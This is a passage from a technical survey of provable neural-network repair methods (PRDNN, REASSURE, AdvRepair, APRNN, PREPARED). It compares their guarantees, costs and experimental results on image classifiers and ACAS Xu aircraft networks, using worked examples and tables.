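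This reduction is exact, so the minimality theorem also holds for regions. It requires piecewise-linear activation functions, because a tanh network has no linear regions. The running time is polynomial in the number of corners, but that number can be very large. Sotoudeh and Thakur's software can list the linear regions of a large network along a line in its input space, or those of a medium-sized network across a plane.

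Faster listing would not remove the obstacle, because the number of corners doubles with each pixel that may vary. If every pixel of a 784-pixel digit image may vary slightly, the resulting box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, even if the network is affine on the whole box. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give this growth as the reason corner-based methods are inefficient on high-dimensional data. PRDNN can therefore guarantee the correct label along a line between two images, but not throughout such a box around an image.

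### Photographs, foggy digits and aircraft

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested point repair on SqueezeNet, using up to 752 of the misleading photographs described in the first section. They tried the repair on each of its ten repairable layers separately and compared the results with fine-tuning that continued until the network classified every photograph correctly. Drawdown is in percentage points.

| Photographs | Drawdown, best layer | Time, best layer | Drawdown, worst layer | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Time, fine-tuning |
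|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1 min 39 s | 39.0 | 8.2 | 9 min 24 s |
| 200 | 1.1 | 2 min 51 s | 40.8 | 9.6 | 26 min 35 s |
| 400 | 5.1 | 4 min 45 s | 51.4 | 11.1 | 1 h 9 min |
| 752 | 5.3 | 8 min 28 s | 58.8 | 13.4 | 2 h 33 min |

The results depended heavily on which layer was repaired. Repairs to early layers did the most damage, although each was the smallest possible for its layer. With all 752 photographs, the solver found a repair for seven layers, timed out on one, and proved that no repair existed for the other two.

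The times for the best layer somewhat understate how long a user would need, because finding that layer requires repairing every layer and measuring the drawdown. For 752 photographs, this takes over four hours in sequence, or 1 hour 26 minutes in parallel. Sotoudeh and Thakur also picked the best layer using the same photographs on which they report drawdown. They did not measure generalization, because the misleading photographs share no feature from which a repair could generalize.

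The region repair experiment used the foggy digits and a classifier with 88,010 parameters. A hundred lines, each from a clean digit to its foggy version, produced 16,024 corners. Repairing the last layer took 18 seconds, and the first section gives the resulting accuracy. Repairing the second-to-last layer took 11 minutes, nearly all of it in the LP solver, and gave a generalization of 42.9 points with a drawdown of only 2.4.

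Fine-tuning was a stronger competitor here. With one choice of settings, it reached a generalization of 60 points and a drawdown of 3.2 points in under two seconds, although it gave no guarantee for the points between its samples. With another choice, drawdown was 31.4 points, and on 50 lines those settings left the network's accuracy close to random guessing. The only such setting to tune in PRDNN is the choice of layer.

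The aircraft experiment used an ACAS Xu network with seven layers, 13,350 parameters and five inputs. The violated safety property covers a five-dimensional region, which the listing software can't handle, so Sotoudeh and Thakur took ten random two-dimensional slices of it. The slices produced over 150,000 corners, and the repair took 21 seconds. Goldberger and colleagues' search had run for days on the same network to repair three points.

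The repaired network was also correct on 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples from outside the repair set, and it made no mistakes on 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly. Fine-tuning introduced 650 mistakes on those inputs. However, PRDNN's proof covers only the slices, which have zero volume in a five-dimensional region, and the repaired network still violates the property on the 290 remaining counterexamples.

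Decoupling contributed nothing to this result. The repair changed only the last layer, which no ReLU follows, so an ordinary network with the same new weights would give identical outputs. The speed came from using an LP and reducing the slices to their corners.

### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li object to changing weights because even a single change can alter the output anywhere in the input space. Their method, REASSURE, instead adds the output of a separate patch network to that of the original. The patch corrects the linear region that contains the faulty input and fades to zero just outside it.

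To find this region, REASSURE runs the network on the faulty input. Each hidden unit then contributes one linear inequality, aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, which keeps the unit on or off, as it was for that input. Together, these inequalities define the region A.

Next, an LP computes an affine correction p(x) = c·x + d that makes the output acceptable on all of A and whose largest value there is as small as possible. An LP cannot contain the product c·x when c and x are both variables, so REASSURE removes it with linear-programming duality, as ProF did in the previous section. This avoids listing the corners of A, so REASSURE can repair linear regions in 784 dimensions.

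On its own, p would change the output everywhere. A support network confines it to A:

g(z) = ReLU(γ·z + 1) − ReLU(γ·z)
s(x) = ReLU(g(b₁ − a₁·x) + … + g(b_k − a_k·x) − k + 1)

Here k is the number of inequalities and γ is a steepness that the user chooses. The function g is 1 when an inequality holds and falls to 0 when it fails by 1/γ or more. As a result, s is 1 on A and drops to 0 a short distance outside. The patch is

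h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·s(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·s(x) − K)

where K is at least as large as p can get, in absolute value, anywhere in the input domain. Where s is 1, the K terms cancel and h equals p. Where s is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive input and h is 0.

Suppose the known fault in the small network is at x = 1.5. Its linear region is [1, 2], where the output is 1, so the smallest correction is a constant −0.2. With γ = 10, the patch fades out between x = 1 and x = 0.9. The patched output is 0.8 on [1, 2], has no jumps, and is unchanged below 0.9. Inputs between 0.8 and 1 still violate the limit because they belong to the neighbouring linear region, which needs its own patch.

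If both patches acted in full at the shared boundary, they would correct it twice. REASSURE therefore applies one region's correction to both regions, then adds the difference between the two corrections on the other region only.

Fu and Li state five theorems about the method:

- **Soundness:** the repaired network satisfies the specification.
- **Completeness:** REASSURE always finds a repair. The correction can always turn the network's output on A into some constant that the specification allows, so the LP has a solution.
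- **Limited side effects:** if γ is large enough, the output does not change on any linear region that doesn't touch A, and a neighbouring region that satisfied the specification still does.
- **Minimality:** if γ is large enough, the largest change in output is no greater than that of any other ReLU network that satisfies the specification and is affine on A.
- **Efficiency:** the running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty regions.

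PRDNN has no comparable completeness theorem, since two of the SqueezeNet layers had no repair. Its minimality theorem bounds the change in the weights, not the change in the outputs.

The phrase "large enough" is a weakness because Fu and Li don't specify how large γ must be. Chi and colleagues later repaired 35 ACAS Xu networks with REASSURE and found that the advisory changed on 85% of test inputs on average. This result is hard to reconcile with the theorem on side effects unless γ was too small.

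### Locality against generalization

Fu and Li's own experiments show very little damage. They repaired a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units on misclassified images from its test set:

| Images repaired | Test accuracy, REASSURE | Test accuracy, PRDNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96.1% |

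The test set contains 10,000 images, so correcting 100 of them raises accuracy by exactly one percentage point. The repaired images account for all of REASSURE's gain, and there is no sign that it corrected any other mistakes.

REASSURE removed all 100 of the watermarks described in the previous section and left accuracy at 96.8%, while Goldberger and colleagues' repairs had reduced it to about 5%. Fu and Li also repaired 87 faulty linear regions of HCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8% with REASSURE and to 85.6% with PRDNN. REASSURE took 2.5 seconds, while PRDNN took 26 and spent 25 of them listing corners.

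Confining a patch to one linear region protects accuracy but limits how well the repair generalizes. A network with hundreds of ReLUs has so many linear regions that a similar faulty image will nearly always fall into a different one, where the patch is zero. Chi and colleagues measured this on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. After repairing some of these, they tested ten other altered versions of each original image. REASSURE corrected 0.3% to 11% of these versions on two fully connected digit classifiers and 3% to 51% on a convolutional one.

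PRDNN corrected between 22% and 92% across the three classifiers. Its drawdown ranged from under 1 point to 77 points, while REASSURE's was zero in every run that finished. Because a weight change acts on all inputs, it can correct some that were not listed for repair, but it can also introduce errors on inputs the network previously classified correctly.

The better choice depends on the fault. Fog affects all digits in a similar way, so a repair that stays within one linear region is nearly useless against it. A local repair is preferable for watermarks because they are isolated. Patches also suit unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a network. *PRUNE* (2025) uses them for this purpose.

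Attaching REASSURE's patch at a hidden layer makes the repair less local. The linear region is then a set of hidden values, so different images with similar features can share a correction. However, locality is guaranteed only for the hidden values, not for the images.

Fu and Li used this version on a modified AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. Repairing it on 50 misleading photographs lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, while PRDNN, which edited the last layer, lowered it to 68.9%. They did not measure whether the hidden-layer patches corrected any other photographs.

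### Patches assigned by a heuristic

AdvRepair, which Chi and colleagues later renamed PatchPro, tries to combine harmless repairs with generalization. For each listed image, it requires the correct label on the whole box of images whose pixels differ from the original by at most r. Each box gets its own patch, usually a single layer without ReLUs. If a separate check finds that an incoming image lies in one of the boxes, the repaired network adds the output of that box's patch to the original network's output.

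AdvRepair trains the patch's weights by gradient descent. It computes the error using DeepPoly, a verifier that uses sloping bounds like those in the first section. DeepPoly computes an upper bound on how far each wrong label's score can exceed the correct label's anywhere in the box. If all these bounds are negative, the patched network is proved to give the correct label throughout the box. If not, AdvRepair splits the box along the input dimension that most affects the bound and continues training, for up to 25 rounds. If any box is still unproved after that, AdvRepair returns the network without a guarantee.

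AdvRepair uses bounds instead of corners, so it can repair 784-dimensional boxes. On all three digit classifiers, it corrected every listed example, up to 1,000 at a time, with no drawdown, in between 13 seconds and 21 minutes. It also repaired a safety property on 35 ACAS Xu networks, averaging 21 seconds per network, without changing the advisory on any of the 5,000 test inputs.

The guarantee for images requires every image in a box to get the same label. A patch could meet this requirement just by adding a large constant to that label's score, so the guarantee depends mostly on the check that recognises whether an image is in the box. The proof covers only one patch at a time, not images that lie in two boxes, where both patches act.

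For images outside all the boxes, AdvRepair uses a heuristic. It takes the label that the original network predicts and adds the outputs of all patches trained for that label. When Chi and colleagues attacked the digit classifiers with AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, 91% to 98% of test images kept their correct label, but no proof guarantees this result.

AdvRepair also depends on having the unaltered image, which it uses to select the patches for every altered version. On two larger classifiers of small colour photographs, 93.4% and 88.3% of images withstood the attack, exactly matching the networks' ordinary accuracy. This suggests that the patches mostly make the network repeat whatever label it gave the unaltered image. In practice an attacker may submit only the altered image, and the network's wrong prediction would then select the wrong patches. Chi and colleagues suggest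 first detecting such images with a sampling method, which succeeds with high probability but not with certainty.

The larger classifiers have no proved repairs. To save computation, AdvRepair attaches their patches near the output. A proof there would have to account for every hidden value that a box of images can produce, but AdvRepair estimates these values from sampled adversarial examples and may miss some. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the repairs are then not guaranteed. The proofs therefore do not cover the heuristic, only the boxes around listed images on the digit classifiers and the safety property on ACAS Xu.

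### What the added parts cost

In a decoupled network, whether a value unit is on depends on a different unit's sum, so the network is not a standard ReLU network. Software that expects ordinary networks, including most verifiers, would need changes to handle it. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave converting it back into an ordinary network to future work. REASSURE's result is still a continuous ReLU network, with extra branches. AdvRepair needs a program outside the network to check whether an input falls in one of its boxes, and the output can jump at the edge of a box.

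The methods also differ in how many parameters they add. According to Fu and Li, PRDNN doubles the number of parameters, however many inputs it repairs. In principle it could store far fewer, since the two channels differ only in the edited layer. REASSURE adds a patch for each linear region it repairs. On HCAS, which has about 3,000 parameters, a patch averaged 66 parameters once redundant inequalities were removed, so REASSURE adds more than PRDNN when it repairs more than about 45 regions. The 87 patches in the experiment would add about 5,700 parameters, nearly twice as many as the original network has.

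Patches are much larger when the input is an image. Each inequality involves every pixel, and the digit classifier above has 512 hidden units, so a single patch could need about 400,000 weights before redundant inequalities are removed, compared with about 269,000 parameters in the classifier itself. On AlexNet, the hidden-layer patches added 500,000 parameters on average, and Fu and Li calculate that patches attached at the input would have needed a thousand times as many. AdvRepair's patches for digits have only 7,850 parameters each, but 1,000 of them add nearly eight million.

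Repair time also grows with the number of images. In Chi and colleagues' tests on the larger fully connected digit classifier, REASSURE took 30 minutes to repair 50 images and two hours to repair 200. It ran out of time or memory with 500.

The repaired network is also slower to run. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the overhead of a decoupled network small, but they give no timings. The two channels compute the same values up to the edited layer, so only that layer and the later ones run twice, and repairs near the output add the least computation. REASSURE has to evaluate every patch on every input, even though most patches are zero on any given input, so each new repair slows down all later predictions.

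## Repairing whole regions without changing the architecture

PRDNN keeps activation patterns fixed by computing them from a separate copy of the weights. APRNN, a tool by Tao and colleagues, keeps a single copy and instead adds constraints to the linear program to stop the ReLUs from switching. The repaired network has the same structure as the original, so it runs at the same speed. One digit classifier took 0.2 seconds to process 10,000 images both before and after repair with APRNN, and 0.35 seconds after repair with PRDNN. Existing verifiers can also check the network APRNN produces.

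### Linear outputs with conditions

APRNN treats the weights of one layer, and the biases of that layer and every later layer, as variables. The extra biases don't create products of variables, because a bias is only added to a sum. Tao and colleagues found that including them improves repairs in practice.

As in the MILP encoding, the values p that reach the edited layer for a listed input are constants, so the layer's sums z = W·p + b are linear in the unknowns W and b. For each ReLU, APRNN then chooses a state and writes down the output h that follows from it:

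on: h = z, with the condition z ≥ 0
off: h = 0, with the condition z ≤ 0.

The next layer computes W′·h + b′. Only b′ is unknown here, so the sums are still linear, and the same step repeats up to the output. The resulting formula for the network's output is linear in the unknowns and exact whenever all the conditions hold. An LP solver can then minimise a combination of the changes in the parameters and the changes in the outputs at the listed inputs, subject to these conditions and the specification.

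APRNN gets the on-off choices by running the original network on a reference input and copying the resulting activation pattern. The reference can be the faulty input itself or a different one, so another can be tried when the LP has no solution. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) later extended this kind of repair to constraints on a network's gradients.

### From corners to regions

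To repair a polytope, APRNN lists its corners and uses the same reference input for all of them. Suppose the layers before the edited one are affine on the polytope. Each sum z in the edited layer is then affine in the input, so its value anywhere in the polytope lies between its smallest and largest values at the corners. If z ≥ 0 at every corner, the unit is on throughout the polytope, and if z ≤ 0 at every corner, it is off throughout. The layer's outputs are therefore also affine on the polytope, and the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the network's output.

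Any point x in the polytope is a weighted average of the corners x₁, …, x_m, with non-negative weights λⱼ that add up to 1. Because the repaired network is affine there,

N(x) = λ₁·N(x₁) + … + λ_m·N(x_m).

If the network is linear on the polytope and A·N(xⱼ) ≤ b at every corner xⱼ, the inequality holds at every point in the polytope, because each point's output is a weighted average of the corner outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur had to find every linear region inside the polytope and list its corners. APRNN needs only the polytope's own corners, because it forces the whole polytope into one linear region.

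Often the earlier layers are not affine on the polytope. APRNN then solves preparatory LPs that have no output constraints and only move the boundaries between linear regions out of the polytope. Each LP edits one layer's weights, but a sequence of them can change many layers. The solver minimises the change in each step separately, so the total change may not be the smallest possible.

### Where to split the interval

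With the first layer's parameters written out, the network from the worked example is

y = ReLU(w1·x + b1) − ReLU(w2·x + b2) + c,

where w1 = w2 = 1, b1 = c = 0 and b2 = −1. The requirement is again y ≤ 0.8 on [0, 2]. At x = 0 the second unit is off, and at x = 2 it is on, so the two corners don't share an activation pattern. If only the output layer may change, the boundary at x = 1 can't move, and [0, 2] must be split there. Each of the pieces [0, 1] and [1, 2] has one pattern, and the LP checks the output at 0, 1 and 2, as the exact repair did.

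If the first layer may change, APRNN can treat [0, 2] as one piece, but the repaired network's output must then be a straight line on that interval. Keeping the second unit on at x = 0 requires b2 ≥ 0. Raising b2 from −1 to 0 is enough, but this change is five times as large as the exact repair, and it makes the output 0 on the whole interval. Keeping the second unit off instead requires a slightly larger change, 1.1, and gives y = 0.4x.

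| Pieces | Smallest total parameter change | Repaired output on [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 1.0 | 0 |
| [0, 1] and [1, 2] | 0.2 | 0.8x up to 1, then 1 − 0.2x |
| [0, 0.8] and [0.8, 2] | 0.2 | min(x, 0.8) |

With a split at 1, the second unit must be inactive on the left piece and active on the right. At x = 1, this requires both w2 + b2 ≤ 0 and w2 + b2 ≥ 0, so the unit's boundary must be at 1. Lowering w1 to 0.8 is then one of the smallest repairs, and it gives the same function as the exact repair.

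A split at 0.8 gives a better result. The conditions become 0.8·w2 + b2 = 0, and the smallest change that satisfies them is raising b2 to −0.8. This is the same bias repair that the MILP found earlier by searching over activation patterns, and it changes the output only where it was wrong. The LP finds it without search, but only because someone chose the right place to split.

### Digits and photographs

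Tao and colleagues first repaired three digit classifiers on 100 foggy images each. A 9×100 network has nine layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer. Drawdown (D) and generalization (G) are in percentage points.

| Network | APRNN: D / G / time | PRDNN: D / G / time | REASSURE: D / G / time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×100 | 1.3 / 31.5 / 5 s | 2.1 / 23.3 / 187 s | 0 / 0 / 8 min |
| 9×100 | 2.7 / 19.1 / 92 s | 9.6 / 9.2 / 11 s | 0 / 0 / 25 min |
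| 9×200 | 1.4 / 24.7 / 372 s | 3.9 / 6.6 / 15 s | 0 / 0 / 4 h 16 min |

APRNN generalized best on all three networks and did less damage than PRDNN, although PRDNN was faster on the two deeper ones. The original networks classified under 20% of the foggy test images correctly, and even the best repair raised accuracy only to about 50%. The comparison also included a lookup table that stores the 100 correct answers. Like REASSURE, it had zero drawdown and zero generalization, and it took under a second to build. A guarantee on listed inputs is therefore easy to obtain, and the value of a repair depends on its effect on other inputs.

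The experiments on photographs used ResNet152, with 60.2 million parameters, and VGG19, with 143.7 million. Each repair covered 50 misclassified images and edited a layer near the output. PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks.

| Network | Images repaired | Time | Drawdown | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | naturally misleading | 49 min | 1.33 | not measured |
| VGG19 | naturally misleading | 61 min | 0.72 | not measured |
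| ResNet152 | foggy | 44 min | 1.32 | 19 |
| VGG19 | foggy | 32 min | 0.02 | 23 |

The generalization test was fairly easy, because it used the same 50 photographs with lighter or heavier fog. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) state in their code release, *APRNN*, that the experiment on misleading photographs needs 384 GB of memory and a graphics card with another 48 GB. They also list higher drawdown there than in the paper, 3.15 points for ResNet152 and 1.86 for VGG19, even for the stored copies of the repaired networks. According to Ma and colleagues, APRNN lets only some rows of the weight matrix change in networks of this size, because a whole layer would need too much memory. The repairs to these large networks also cover only a small set of listed points.

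The region experiment on digits used the 9×100 network and five misclassified foggy eights. Tao and colleagues rotated each eight to seven angles between −30° and 30° and required the network to label every image in the polytope with these seven rotated images as corners as an 8. The polytopes lie in a 784-dimensional space, but each has only seven corners, so the repair took only 59 seconds. Accuracy rose by 0.07 points on clean digits and from 36.5% to 97.5% on other foggy eights rotated in the same way.

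The points inside these polytopes are blends of the seven rotated images, which differ from images rotated to intermediate angles. The evidence for intermediate angles comes only from tests, but it is strong, with accuracy rising from 35.8% to 99.3%. Both test sets contain only eights, so we can't tell from them whether the repaired network now mistakes other foggy digits for eights.

PRDNN can't handle these polytopes, so it repaired 3,187 two-dimensional linear regions sampled from them. The repair took 64 minutes and generalized almost as well, but violations remained elsewhere in the polytopes. REASSURE didn't finish repairing the sampled regions within a day. It repaired 500 points in 2 hours 46 minutes, but the network grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image.

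APRNN also accepts activation functions that are linear over only part of their range. Hardswish, for instance, is 0 below −3, equals its input above 3 and curves in between. The conditions push every unit's input into one of the linear ranges, often far from its original value. When a 3×100 Hardswish network was repaired on 100 foggy images, drawdown was 25 points. With GELU, the smooth function in most transformer language models, drawdown was 42 points and generalization was only 14 points. Tao and colleagues leave reducing this damage to future work.

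### An aircraft network repaired everywhere

The most complete guarantee is for the ACAS Xu network that PRDNN had repaired only on two-dimensional slices. Tao and colleagues began with 24 small five-dimensional boxes that contained known violations. Within each box, the network had to satisfy all five safety properties that apply to it and give the same advisory at every point.

APRNN repaired the boxes in 56 seconds. The repaired network was also correct on all 169,625 violating points collected outside the boxes. However, it violated a property on about 1.7 million (0.6%) of 284 million points that the original network had handled safely. PRDNN, working from 1,368 sampled points, took 14 minutes, and its repaired network still violated the specification inside the boxes. The repair corrected 92.6% of the violating points and introduced errors on 0.45% of the safe ones.

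They then removed the remaining violations by repairing the network over the whole valid input space. They divided the space into 230 boxes and cut each box into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles, which have six corners each compared with a box's 32. The repaired network needs to be affine only on each simplex, so its slope can still change within a box. With all 27,600 simplices in the specification, the repair took 102 seconds, and the resulting network provably satisfies all five properties for every valid input. The proof doesn't show how often the repair changed advisories that were already safe, and Tao and colleagues don't report that figure.

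### When the LP is too large

The running time is polynomial in the number of corners, but a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ of them. Describing the box by inequalities takes only 2n, two for each input, so nearly all of the running time comes from describing it by its corners. Tao and colleagues measured how long repair takes on the 3×100 digit classifier when a few pixels of one foggy image can vary by up to 0.1. With 16 pixels (65,536 corners), the repair took 3 hours 40 minutes. When they divided the image into blocks and shifted all the pixels in a block together, they reached 14 dimensions within their limit of 20,000 seconds.

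The LP grows this fast because every corner needs its own conditions. The edited layer in this network has 100 units, each with 100 incoming weights and a bias, so each corner adds 100 conditions with 101 coefficients each, or about 10,000 coefficients. For 65,536 corners this comes to 660 million, before counting any constraints on the output. Ma and colleagues report that the LP for a repair in 16 dimensions had over a billion coefficients and took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to solve. At 20 dimensions, the conditions on this layer alone would have over ten billion coefficients.

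In the original tests, drawdown stayed below 0.5 points even with 16 pixels. Ma and colleagues used other images and settings and found drawdown of up to 20 points in 16 dimensions, but at most 1.3 points in fewer than ten dimensions. On a small convolutional network for colour photographs, APRNN could repair boxes of only up to nine dimensions, or five when it had to repair several at once.

Cutting boxes into simplices doesn't avoid this growth. The method that cuts a five-dimensional box into 120 simplices cuts a 16-dimensional box into 16!, or about 21 trillion. Tao and colleagues conclude that they can't feasibly specify robustness to small changes in all 784 pixels this way, and suggest working directly from the inequalities in future research.

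### When the LP has no solution

An LP that is small enough to solve can also be infeasible even though a repair exists. Tao and colleagues give an example with three listed inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which lie in the same linear region of a small network. The output must be at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3 and at most 0.5 at 3.5. If the network stays affine across all three, its output at 3 is the average of the other two outputs, which is at most 0.45, so no choice of weights satisfies the LP.

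The network can satisfy all three requirements if it bends between the points. APRNN finds such a repair when the input 2.5 takes its activation pattern from a reference point at 1.5, on the other side of a boundary. PRDNN fails because its activation channel never changes. REASSURE's completeness argument also fails, because no single constant is allowed at all three points. According to Tao and colleagues, its software doesn't detect the conflict and returns an incorrect network.

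A larger machine may solve an LP that has run out of memory, but it can't help with one that has no solution. In that case the user has to try other reference inputs, free a different layer or cut the region into smaller pieces, which adds corners. In Ma and colleagues' 20 repairs in 16 dimensions, one LP had no solution and another ran out of memory. They also had infeasible LPs on two of 12 VGG image classifiers, with only 50 listed images. Fixed patterns may not be the only cause there, because Ma and colleagues also capped the size of each weight change and freed only part of a layer.

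How the input space is divided matters as much as which patterns are chosen. When Ma and colleagues divided the input space of each ACAS Xu network into just over 500 parts, APRNN repaired only 8 of 36 networks for a single safety property. It failed on the network that Tao and colleagues had repaired for five properties using 27,600 simplices.

APRNN is sound because any solution of the LP satisfies the conditions, and the output formula is exact under those conditions. (Wurm notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them, which could break a constraint that holds with no margin.) APRNN isn't complete, because the LP covers only weights that produce the chosen patterns. This doesn't matter for a single listed input, since the output biases alone can move the output to any value. With more inputs, the possible combinations of patterns multiply, and trying them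 all would require an exponential search, as in the MILP. Since repairing even one hidden layer is NP-hard, no polynomial-time method can be complete for that problem unless P = NP.

For regions, even trying every pattern would not be enough. The repair min(x, 0.8) bends at 0.8, inside the piece [0, 1], so no choice of patterns for [0, 1] and [1, 2] can produce it.

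## Bounding the output while the weights are still unknown

PREPARED (Tao and Thakur, 2024) works from a box's inequalities instead of its corners, so it can repair a box in which every pixel of an image varies. Like interval bound propagation, it computes upper and lower bounds on the output layer by layer, but it expresses them as linear constraints in which the new weights are variables. An LP solver then looks for the smallest weight change whose bounds satisfy the specification.

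Verifiers' bounds don't transfer directly to repair, because the sloping lines they use to bound a ReLU depend on numerical limits for its input. If the weights before the ReLU can still change, those limits have to allow for every possible edit, which makes them so loose that they are nearly useless.

### Bounds that contain the new weights

Consider a single product w·x, where x lies between the known numbers l and u, and w is the unknown weight. For any given w, the product is largest at one end of the range, so its maximum is the larger of l·w and u·w. The sign of w determines which one that is, but the LP doesn't need to know the sign. It uses a new variable V with

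V ≥ l·w and V ≥ u·w,

which makes V an upper bound either way. A lower bound V′ has to satisfy V′ ≤ l·w and V′ ≤ u·w. All four constraints are linear because l and u are numbers. Adding up these bounds for all of a unit's inputs, plus its bias, gives the exact range of the unit's sum over the box.

The upper bound for a ReLU is just as simple. If Z is the upper bound on its input, the output bound H must satisfy H ≥ Z and H ≥ 0. The lower bound is harder because, if Z′ is the lower bound on the input, a valid H′ satisfies H′ ≤ Z′ or H′ ≤ 0, and an LP can't express "or". PREPARED therefore sets H′ = c·Z′, with a constant c between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. This bound is exact if c = 0 and the unit may be off, or if c = 1 and the unit is always on. Otherwise it is too low.

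In the next layer, the limits on the inputs are LP variables, so an unknown weight there would multiply an unknown limit. PREPARED avoids this by keeping the later layers' weights at their original values and freeing only their biases, so it has the same unknowns as APRNN. The layers before the edited one stay frozen, and an ordinary verifier such as DeepPoly computes the limits on the values entering the edited layer.

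To enforce an inequality on the outputs, PREPARED replaces each output that has a positive coefficient with its upper bound and each output that has a negative coefficient with its lower bound. For a digit classifier to prefer 3 to 5, the lowest possible score for 3 must be at least the highest possible score for 5, even if no single image produces both scores. Several regions can share one LP, with a separate set of bounds for each. Either-or specifications need a MILP, and the encoding makes the network satisfy the same alternative throughout the region, which is stricter than necessary.

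### Cost and coverage

Tao and Thakur prove that the LP can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the network, and that every solution is a valid repair. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. An affine layer with m inputs and n outputs needs 4mn + 2n constraints, and a ReLU layer needs three per unit. The first affine layer of the 3×100 digit classifier therefore needs 313,800 constraints for a box in which all 784 pixels vary, while APRNN needed 65,536 corners for 16 pixels.

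The paper constructs bounds for affine layers, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and ELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), though the software didn't yet support sigmoid. For tanh and sigmoid, the upper bound must lie above both a flat line and a sloping line that touches the curve, and the lower bound must lie below a similar pair. There is no such construction for attention, the operation in which a transformer multiplies values computed from different words, so PREPARED can edit a transformer only after its last attention layer.

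### What a tighter bound gains

In the worked example, the network is y = v1·ReLU(x) + v2·ReLU(x−1), and the requirement is y ≤ 0.8 on [0, 2]. If only v1 and v2 may change, PREPARED receives the ranges [0, 2] and [0, 1] for the two hidden values. Its constraints then reduce to 2·v1 ≤ 0.8, so it returns the interval repair, v1 = 0.4, a change of 0.6. Both ranges are exact, and so are the bounds for the output layer considered alone. Precision is lost because PREPARED receives only the ranges, not the fact that both hidden values depend on the same x.

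A lower line with a slope α between 0 and 1, as in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), keeps that dependence. Here ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(x−1) ≥ α·(x−1), so for negative v2

y ≤ v1·x + α·v2·(x−1).

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so it stays below 0.8 if it does so at 0 and at 2:

−α·v2 ≤ 0.8 and 2·v1 + α·v2 ≤ 0.8.

For a fixed α, both conditions are linear in the unknown weights, and an LP can find the smallest repair.

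| Slope α | v1 | v2 | Cost | Largest y on [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | −1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With the right slope, the relaxation adds no error and the LP finds the exact repair. A slope of 0 gives a loose bound, which damages accuracy. The solver has to lower the bound to 0.8, and the real output, which was already well below the bound, falls to half the permitted value. ProF keeps a similar link between hidden values and inputs when it edits an output layer.

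PREPARED can recover some of the loss if the user cuts the region into pieces. With [0, 2] cut into 20 equal pieces, the smallest repair is about 0.27. This quickly becomes impractical in higher dimensions, because cutting every dimension multiplies the number of pieces.

### When the LP finds nothing

Loose bounds can also prevent PREPARED from finding any repair, even when one exists. Suppose the network must also satisfy y ≥ 0.5 on [1, 2]. The exact repair satisfies this, since its output there falls from 0.8 to 0.6. But PREPARED still needs v1 ≤ 0.4 for the upper limit, and its lower bound on [1, 2] is at most v1, so it also needs v1 ≥ 0.5, and the LP has no solution.

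If the network also has an adjustable output bias, the LP becomes solvable, but its smallest repair, y = 0.3·ReLU(x) + 0.2, removes the second hidden unit. It changes the parameters by 1.9 in total, more than nine times as much as the exact repair.

### Competition benchmarks

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and properties from 12 of the 15 benchmarks in the 2022 verification competition. Two of the others needed sigmoid, and for the third, a VGG image network, computing the bounds for the frozen layers ran out of memory.

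No efficient method for the same task existed, so each baseline ran an ordinary editing method until a verifier confirmed the result. One used DL2, which adds a penalty for violations to the training loss. Another used APRNN to repair the counterexamples that DL2 found.

| Task | Time limit | PREPARED | DL2 with verifier | APRNN with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violated property | 10 min | 423 of 423 | 185 | 117 |
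| All properties of a network | 1 h | 62 of 66 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED finished most problems within ten seconds and took at most 45 seconds for any single property. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it solved all 47 single-property problems, while APRNN with a verifier solved five and DL2 solved none.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because an ordinary feed-forward network always has a trivial repair for one property of this kind: set the edited weights to zero and use the output biases to give the same permitted answer for every input. Tao and Thakur capped each parameter change at 10, which may rule this out in some cases. The competition provides no data for measuring accuracy, so they could not report whether the repaired networks were still useful. All four failures occurred when a network had to satisfy several properties at once, which a constant output often can't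 do.

### Image classifiers

The image experiments did measure accuracy. One network, with 17.2 million parameters, sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The other has 51.9 million parameters and was trained on TinyImageNet, a harder collection, where it is right only 28.85% of the time. For each network, Tao and Thakur chose 50 misclassified foggy images and required the correct label throughout a box around each one, within which every pixel value could vary by up to 0.5/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet.

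They also added two competitors based on SABR and STAPS, training methods designed to make networks provably robust. Each table cell gives the CIFAR-10 result, then the TinyImageNet result. The generalization column counts correct answers on 200 versions of the same photographs with lighter or heavier fog.

| Method | Boxes proved, of 50 | Drawdown, points | Other fog levels, of 200 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
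| PREPARED | 50 / 50 | 4.0 / 0.7 | 189 / 149 | 88 s / 11 min |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 / 47 | 5.7 / 6.0 | 197 / 190 | 80 min / 4 h (limit) |
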